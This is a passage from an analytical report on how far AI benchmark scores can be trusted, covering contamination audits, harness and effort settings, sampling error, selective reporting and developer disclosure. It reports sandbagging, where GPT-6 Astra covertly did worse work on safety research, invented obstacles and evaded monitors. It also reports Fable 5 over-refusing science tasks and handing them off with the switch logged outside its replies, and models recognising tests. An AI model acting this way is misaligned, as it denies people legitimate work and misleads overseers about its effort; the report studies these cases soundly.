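| 5,000 | 99% | 91% |

A negative audit of a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be clean or to have seen 20% of the items. With a known baseline, a negative result on 500 items lowers the probability of exposure only from 50% to 39%, while one on 2,000 items lowers it to 14%. On the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline section, an audit would have only a 68% chance of detecting exposure even if the model had seen every task.

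A positive result may come from distribution shift. In this example the auditor is looking for a rise of 0.06 standard deviations, and a slight difference in style between the suspect and clean questions could produce the same rise. Adding questions makes this worse. With 2,000 questions and a known but slightly mismatched baseline, the auditor's test would flag a clean model 85% of the time.

The power formula is an approximation. Shihab and colleagues used it to size very small audits for 80% power, and the real power was lower in all nine settings. They got better results by simulating the audit on items they knew were seen or unseen. Outsiders auditing a closed model generally have no such items, so they can't measure d or work out how much a negative result means.

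The value of d also depends on the kind of exposure. In an experiment with a small model, paraphrased questions left a trace about 70% as strong as exact copies did, and answers without their questions left no detectable trace.

These limits apply to signals that models also produce to some extent when they haven't seen the test. If a model recites a question with its original typo, that one example may be enough to show exposure, however small the benchmark is. Recall is therefore the most convincing evidence of exposure that an outsider is likely to get for a closed model, but a model that doesn't recite any questions may still have seen them.

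### Looking inside the model

When a model reads a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these activations. Earlier research found that probes can predict whether a statement is true or whether the model will answer correctly, so they might also detect whether the model has seen a question before. Unlike a likelihood test, which uses a measure chosen in advance, a probe can learn which pattern to look for.

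A working probe could help distinguish between explanations that fit the same scores. For example, some models did worse on GSM1k than on the older GSM8K, which could be because they had memorised GSM8K's questions or because they had adapted to its style. A probe that detected familiarity with the questions themselves would support the first explanation.

Probes have the same weakness as the other methods, because they respond to any difference between the two sets of questions. Braun reviews an earlier probe that seemed to work on the before-and-after Wikipedia passages. It scored 54.0 and 51.9, where guessing scores 50, on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, using seen and unseen questions from the same benchmarks. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice.

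Braun designed a stricter procedure in which the probe uses activations from before the model sees the answer, since later activations may reflect whether the model can solve the question. The procedure also estimates how different two sets of unseen questions would appear, and subtracts that difference. Braun tried it on models from Oren and colleagues' experiment that had seen half of a benchmark either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for the model with 7 exposures, and more exposure should have produced a stronger signal. The p-value rose to 0.07 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the subtracted estimate.

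The probe found no reliable signal even after 50 exposures, although the item-order test had detected every test set that appeared ten or more times. Braun tested only a few fairly small models, and the signal could exist in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Even a working probe would need the model's weights and a set of matching unseen questions, which most benchmarks don't have. A developer that wanted to hide contamination could also remove the pattern a probe detects while keeping most of the score gain.

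## How much does a score depend on how the test was run?

Even if a model has never seen a test, its score depends on how the test is run. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games, in a setup that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. In the test's standard setup, it scored 70.3%, about ten points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer who wants the better model for these games would pick Astra or Fable depending on which results they read.

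### The choices behind one number

The tester chooses the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can remember, how long it may reason (its "effort" setting), how many attempts it gets, and when to cut it off for using too much time or money. Afterwards, the tester decides how to count the questions the model didn't answer. Several of these choices can change a score by more than the usual gap between rival models.

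| Choice | Model and test | One way | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 on MMLU | 37.7% with none | 43.9% with up to five |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 17.5% at low | 62.7% at maximum |
| Number of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench | 55.9% in one | 68.7% within four |
| Limit on turns | GPT-5.6 Sol on recent browser flaws | 5.5% with a 300-turn limit | 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

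The effort figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last two rows are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

Effort can also decide which model comes first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models tie at 62 if Fable runs one level lower. But higher effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks.

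The effect of prompts is harder to judge because testers rarely report a score without the special wording. FrontierCode grades whether maintainers would merge a patch. For this test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and aim for clean, mergeable code. The message resembles part of the instructions in Codex, and OpenAI did not optimise it for the test, so the score fairly reflects what Codex users get. But Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the test and Fable 5 scored 64.9%, so even a small effect from the message would matter when comparing them.

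### Questions the model refuses

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. It handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in its reply, so a tester who read only the replies would have credited Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators noticed, and compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 had done alone and on the full set with Opus 4.8's help.

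A model's score can depend on how the tester treats refusals. In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 35 of 100 tasks and solves 26 of the other 65. It scores 26% if refusals count as failures and 40% if the tester leaves them out. If a second model takes over the refused tasks and solves seven of them, the pair scores 33%.

OpenAI handled refusals by Anthropic's models in three ways within one announcement. On a health test, it let Opus 5 answer in place of Fable 5.1. It left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most questions. On two others, it listed results from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, under Fable's name, with a footnote. Each choice is defensible if the aim is to find out what a model can do, but a customer who will run into the refusals at work should want them counted as failures.

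OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the released model's safeguards. At launch, the version customers got refused to write such attacks, even as a demonstration.

### What announcements leave out

That announcement is fairly open about these choices, and many of its 17 footnotes describe them. But it lists each score as the highest at any effort level without naming the level, gives the number of attempts for only a few tests, and includes no margins of error. OpenAI also warns that it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where outputs may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

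When test methods are not fully disclosed, readers may be unable to tell why two scores for the same model differ. OpenAI lists Astra at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists it at 34.2%. OpenAI does not specify the scoring rule, so the higher figure might be average partial credit and the lower one the share of tasks passed in full. The two runs might also have used different harnesses or sets of tasks.

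### ARC-AGI-3 in two setups

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how well agents learn something unfamiliar. The model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve all of the games, but many need more actions than the median or don't finish, so an average person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on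 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48% on the public games.

OpenAI wrote that article in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games. Sol could already beat commercial video games, so OpenAI read through its attempts and found two problems with the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

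OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which means summarising the history when it grows too long instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reported that the two sides still disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In September, ARC Prize began reporting two scores. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

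Three leading models from October and November scored as follows. The standard results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The adapter results are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

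In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, which would still put it ahead of Astra. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is almost certainly an adapter score. ARC Prize's results table has no column for the harness, but its figures for Astra and Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports.

### The case for each setup

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models and not from their makers' software. It also argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with that. Deciding what to write down is part of the task, and Astra did this well, keeping notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

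OpenAI replies that the same interface does not suit every model equally. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and ChatGPT and Codex work that way too. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions most customers will never use. The efficiency figures support this. On the game runs that GPT-6 Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

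For someone who will use Astra in Codex, the adapter score on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant. A firm that builds its own agents behind a generic interface, perhaps so that it can switch providers easily, is closer to the standard harness. But the adapter scores do little to help choose between the three leading models, because all three are within three points of 100%. In the standard harness, their scores span 31 points.

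The harness also changes how much the effort setting matters. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, and it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six settings. A model that retains its earlier reasoning apparently has much less to work out at each step.

Most of the trouble comes from tables that mix the two setups. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 in September. ARC Prize also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, from the other setup, which makes the rise look like 92 points. OpenAI's launch table likewise puts Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, though a footnote mentions Astra's different harness. The Opus 5 score is from July and covers only one effort level because the testing window was too short to try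 more, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 70-point gap therefore reflects differences in harness, and perhaps in effort, as well as between the models.

The harness does not explain the whole score, although the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests it does. OpenAI's two settings are much like the adapter's, and with them Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. Astra plays far better than Sol in either setup.

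### Stronger harnesses

A harness can change much more than memory settings. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% on the same games with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% with Schema. The models' weights, which are set during training, did not change.

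These scores are somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher of the two scores. Rerunning only the low-scoring games in this way raises the average even if the second model or setting is no better than the first. If a model gets 90 on a game half the time and 50 the other half, its true average is 70, but it would average 80 under this rule. The public games were also available to anyone designing a harness. Still, neither point comes close to explaining a rise of 82 points.

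Schema is good news for a firm with engineers, which may get far more out of a model than its official score indicates. It's less helpful to a firm that will use the model as sold. The same question applies to any agent benchmark whose testers improve the harness between rounds, as the Remote Labor Index's testers did.

Harnesses affect safety scores as well. On an internal OpenAI test of harmful mistakes in computer use, Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. With an automatic reviewer checking the agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Astra was safer in both setups, but Sol's rate fell from about nine times Astra's to a little over twice.

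### One attempt or several

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A developer could truthfully report that the same model scored 30%, allowing one attempt per task, or 83%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The second number is the right one if the successful attempt is easy to identify, as when software either runs or crashes. If a person has to read five legal memos to find the sound one, the reading may cancel out the time the model saved.

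Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent, as GPT-4o's results on τ-bench showed. Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four attempts would have solved about 96% if each had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task. Instead, Sol kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once. Extra attempts therefore help much less, and a buyer can't work out how much they help from the single-attempt score.

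Comparisons are only fair if every model gets the same number of attempts. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its lead over Sol was about 31 or 32 points when both models got the same number of attempts, but comparing Astra's four attempts with Sol's one would show a lead of 43 points.

### Sampling error

Even when testers make the same choices every time, a score depends on which questions the test includes. If a model would correctly answer a share p of all possible similar questions, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 questions and 4.6 with 100.

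The difference between two models has a larger error, because both scores are uncertain. On a test with 100 questions, two equally good models with true scores of 70% would end up at least five points apart nearly half the time. With 500 questions, that would happen about 9% of the time. (This treats the two models' errors as independent.)

In multi-part tests such as ARC-AGI-3, the precision of a score depends more on the number of games than on the number of levels, because a model that misunderstands a game is likely to fail most of its levels. If a model's scores on the 25 public games have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when it solves some and fails others, the standard error of its average is 8 points.

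Publishing a score's margin of error helps readers see which gaps to take seriously. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results on a software-engineering test, with one attempt per task and a margin for every score. Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% ± 6.3. The margin on the difference is about 8.8 points, so Fable 5's 20-point lead is clearly real. The next four models all scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, and their order could easily be due to chance.

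### Picking the best of many variants

Chance also inflates a score when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On a 100-question test where every version's true score is 70%, the expected best result is about 77%. With 500 questions, it is about 73%.

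If the variants do differ, choosing the top scorer is sensible and some of its lead is real. When the true differences are as large as the errors, luck accounts for about half of the winner's apparent advantage. The bias is smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because they then share some of the luck. It disappears if the developer retests the winner on new questions and reports only the second score.

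A headline score that is the best of several effort settings is slightly biased in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3 averaged 98.3% across the six settings. OpenAI's headline score was the highest of these, 99.9%, which came from the "high" setting rather than the maximum.

Chatbot Arena is the best-known case of developers testing several variants of a model and choosing which scores to publish. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. When one model leads another by 100 points, users are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that a few large developers could test many variants privately and choose which results became public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama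 4 release.

If those 27 had been equally good, the best would have looked about two standard errors better than it was, or 20 rating points if the standard error is 10. Users would hardly notice a 20-point difference, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, but it could move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers got more of the site's data, which they could use for training. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with those developers.

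LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the analysis, saying that any developer could submit models for private testing and that one developer's decision to submit more did not make the ranking unfair to the others. Open access doesn't remove the statistical bias, since a small developer with one variant still has only one score to choose from. A better defence is that a released model keeps collecting votes, and the new votes aren't affected by the luck that helped it get selected. The inflation should then fade over time, although a launch announcement may already have used the early rating.

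### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rated version was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers. People could download only a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena added it.

LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to please human voters. A margin of error would not have helped a buyer, because the first rating could have been accurate for a model the buyer could not get. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but readers had to notice that and guess that it mattered.

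### Models that act differently by context

A score may also depend on what the model thinks the work is for, because that can affect how hard it tries. OpenAI published evidence of this in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

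A safety team that relied on the first figure would get 10 finished items where it expected 16, and would probably blame the difficulty of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so the problem isn't common to all language models. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

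Models may also act differently if they can tell they are being tested. In the 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do as well as people now.

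A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, though recognition doesn't prove that it does. The risk is greatest for safety tests, where testers hope to see careful behaviour. It exists for ordinary work too. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what its user wanted. ARC Prize avoids part of this problem by not telling models how it will score them.

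An ordinary benchmark can't reveal such differences because it presents every task the same way. OpenAI found the gap in Astra's work only because it kept the tasks the same and changed their stated purpose.

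## What do AI developers disclose about training data and testing?

OpenAI could study what changed Astra's behaviour because it could run any test on the model. Customers mostly depend on what developers publish. The main document is the system card, in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results at release.

### Two developers compared

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, has more than 200 pages but describes the training data and process in less than one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises OpenAI's disclosure about its training data, which a California law requires. The table combines that disclosure with OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

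| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Public internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data | Public material, partners, users and human trainers, synthetic data (one summary for all of OpenAI's systems) |
| Effort setting | Maximum, unless stated | Highest score at any setting, which is not named |
| Attempts | Average of five, unless stated | Stated for a few tests |
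| Margin of error | Given for some tests | None |

Neither description helps a reader find out whether the training data included a particular test. Anthropic mentions filtering and removing duplicates, but its section on training data doesn't mention removing test items. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful changes to that section in the card for the newer Fable 5.2.

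Anthropic is much more open about testing. It ran most of the tests itself, but for two command-line benchmarks it also gives public leaderboard results for two of its models. Anthropic's own figures are 0.5 points higher, 2.5 lower, 1.0 lower and 3.3 higher than the leaderboard results. On average they are less than 0.1 points higher, so these four comparisons show no sign that Anthropic's testers favoured their own models.

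Disclosure also helps readers see when two scores aren't comparable. On the extended version of FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% and Astra, with its extra message from OpenAI, scored 64.5%. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced the unrequested changes that lowered its score, but the reported score comes from testing without that instruction. Because of these differences in instructions, the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence that Astra performs better.

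Outsiders can't repeat some of the testing choices that developers disclose. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reports results on this internal version. The corrections probably make the scores more meaningful, but nobody else can run the corrected test unless Anthropic shares it, and its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

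The training cutoff is useful because readers can compare it with the date of a test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have a cutoff of June 2026. One of the tests, ArXivMath, turns the abstracts of recent mathematics papers into problems, and Anthropic used the 49 problems from June 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these abstracts may be in the training data and that it hasn't checked, although it has the data and could have searched it for them. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7%, a difference of a little over two problems. Two or three leaked abstracts could explain that, but so could chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 points.

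Published details can also be wrong. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one test, and the model's name on several charts. These errors are small, and the card shows the corrections.

Most documents about AI tests disclose less than Anthropic's. Angulo and colleagues had two coders check 41 of them. About half came from seven organisations, and the rest were research papers. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, meaning the effort, time and number of attempts the model got. None addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, mainly about which questions applied to which documents, so the 13% is a rough figure.

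Anyone can run an open-weight model, fix its settings and repeat a published test, which resolves most doubts about the test harness. But developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Olmo 3 is an exception, since its training data is also public.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of developers' openness is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford. Companies get one point for each of 100 indicators they meet, covering how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, with an average of 40 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

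| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Reports from 7 companies, and the Index team's own work for 6 |

Each edition used a different method, so the rise and sharp fall in these averages don't reliably show how much openness changed. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports that year, which accounts for some of the 21-point rise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators for the latest edition and made several existing ones stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. The team also scored some companies for the first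 time, including xAI and Midjourney, which received the lowest scores. Measuring the actual decline in openness would require scoring the same companies against the same indicators in both years.

The Index is also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covered models including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Its main conclusion about training data probably still holds, judging by the Fable 5.1 card.

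### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

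Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that supplied the most content, usually the top 10%. They can describe most other data in general terms. The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to describe their training data under 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. Popular AI points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The law also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair-competition law.

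xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, is trying to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, that they only have to be high-level, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

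Neither law lets a reader check a benchmark for contamination. For example, the fixes behind SWE-bench Verified came from public projects on GitHub. A European summary might list GitHub among the main domains, and a Californian one might mention public code, but both would be true whether the model had seen all 500 fixes or its developer had removed every one. A buyer would need to know how many test items matched something in the training data, and neither law requires developers to disclose that.

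The summaries might still help with rarer sources. If a benchmark came entirely from one small website and the summary listed that site, the buyer would have good reason to suspect that the training data included the benchmark. The buyer would learn little if the site was missing, because it might have been too small to list.

EU regulators can see more than the public can. The AI Act requires most developers to keep technical documentation on their training data, how they filtered it and how they tested the model, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask whether the training data overlaps with particular tests, but buyers wouldn't necessarily learn the answer.

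### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also influence a test by paying for it. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

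OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get.

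The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness and more computing power in its own test, the set of problems had changed, and the released model was different from the one tested in December. The lower score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

It makes sense for developers to fund such tests, because professional mathematicians are expensive and AI companies have the money and need hard problems. But a company can pay for problems without seeing them, and access is what matters when comparing models. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, its staff could look at the problems and learn what kind of mathematics to work on, which rival developers couldn't do.

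The 50 held-back problems are only a weak check on this. If a model solves about 25% of the problems overall, the difference between its scores on those 50 and the other 250 has a standard error of about 7 points. Only a gap of about 13 points or more would clearly be more than chance.

The secrecy did harm that a simple disclosure could have avoided. If they had known about OpenAI's access from the start, readers could have allowed for it when they saw the 25% score in December, and the mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to take part.

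### METR's access to Anthropic

Some developers privately show outsiders more than they publish. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR several kinds of access to assess whether Anthropic's models might automate AI research.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with only a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate long research projects, but said testing alone could not establish a limit without more hard tasks.

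By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 on similar terms.

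A long list of scores protects against a developer picking its best results, although METR can't confirm 212 scores by reading them, and the scores don't show whether the model had seen the tests. The capabilities summary in the Fable 5.1 card covers only 13 benchmarks. Suppose a less honest developer compared a new model with an equally good one on 212 tests, and the chance differences in score had a standard deviation of 3 points. If it published only the 13 results most favourable to the new model, that model would appear to lead by about 6 points on average, even though the full 212 results would show no lead.

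Anthropic doesn't seem to have picked its results this way. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lead in nine of the 14 rows in its summary table and trail in the other five. In four of those five, the leading model is also Anthropic's.

METR got its deepest access between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

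METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Readers could more easily choose between these explanations if the other developers disclosed how much they had trained their models for the tests.

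Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Otherwise, readers would have assumed that METR based its conclusions mainly on the published evidence.

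Private access also showed that an accurate public report can omit something important. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that it was plausible the true figure was above it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

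Outsiders with access can also catch plain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

### The case for secrecy

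Developers have a serious commercial reason not to publish their training data. Finding out which data to collect and how to mix it takes years of expensive experiments, and publishing the data would give rivals the results for free. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could tip off competitors.

Copyright law gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they trained it on pirated books. A detailed list of training data would show potential plaintiffs whether their work was used. Even a developer that believes its training is lawful could spend a great deal defending itself, and it might avoid being sued at all if it disclosed nothing.

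Secrecy may sometimes also be safer for everyone else. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research go much faster, publishing it could help less careful developers do the same. Some test details also have to stay private for the test to work. If a developer published the private questions it had removed from its training data, it would give them to every other developer.

These arguments are strong for data sources and training methods, but much weaker for test settings. Rivals learn very little from knowing that a score is an average of five attempts at maximum effort. Anthropic publishes such details for many tests and still competes well, so disclosing them can't do much commercial harm.

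Developers could also publish overlap counts, which show how many of a benchmark's questions have a close match in the training data. A statement that 12% of the questions had a match would reveal almost nothing about a developer's other sources. A copyright holder might learn something from it if the benchmark came from a single book, but few benchmarks do. A bigger obstacle is that the first company to publish such counts would look worse than rivals that published nothing, even if the rivals had trained their models on more of the test questions. Regulators or leaderboard operators therefore have a reason to ask every developer for the same figures.

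### Confidential audits

An auditor could produce these counts without making the data public. The auditor would search the developer's training data for exact and reworded copies of a benchmark's questions, then publish only the number of matches and the model's separate scores on matched and unmatched questions.

In the earlier example, a model has seen 30% of a test, gets 95% of those questions right and 50% of the others, and so scores 63.5%. A buyer given both separate scores could see that 50% is the better guide to how the model handles new questions. The matched questions might just be easier, so the auditor should also run a second model that certainly hasn't seen the test. If it scores about the same on both groups, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Even then, the 50% could be too high, because training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise scores on the rest.

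Searching all of a developer's data for reworded copies in such an audit would also take a lot of computing power, and the auditor would have to trust that the developer had provided all of it. If the test is private, bringing its questions into the company could expose them to the developer. The auditor could convert each run of words into a code that is hard to reverse and compare only the codes, but that would find only exact copies.

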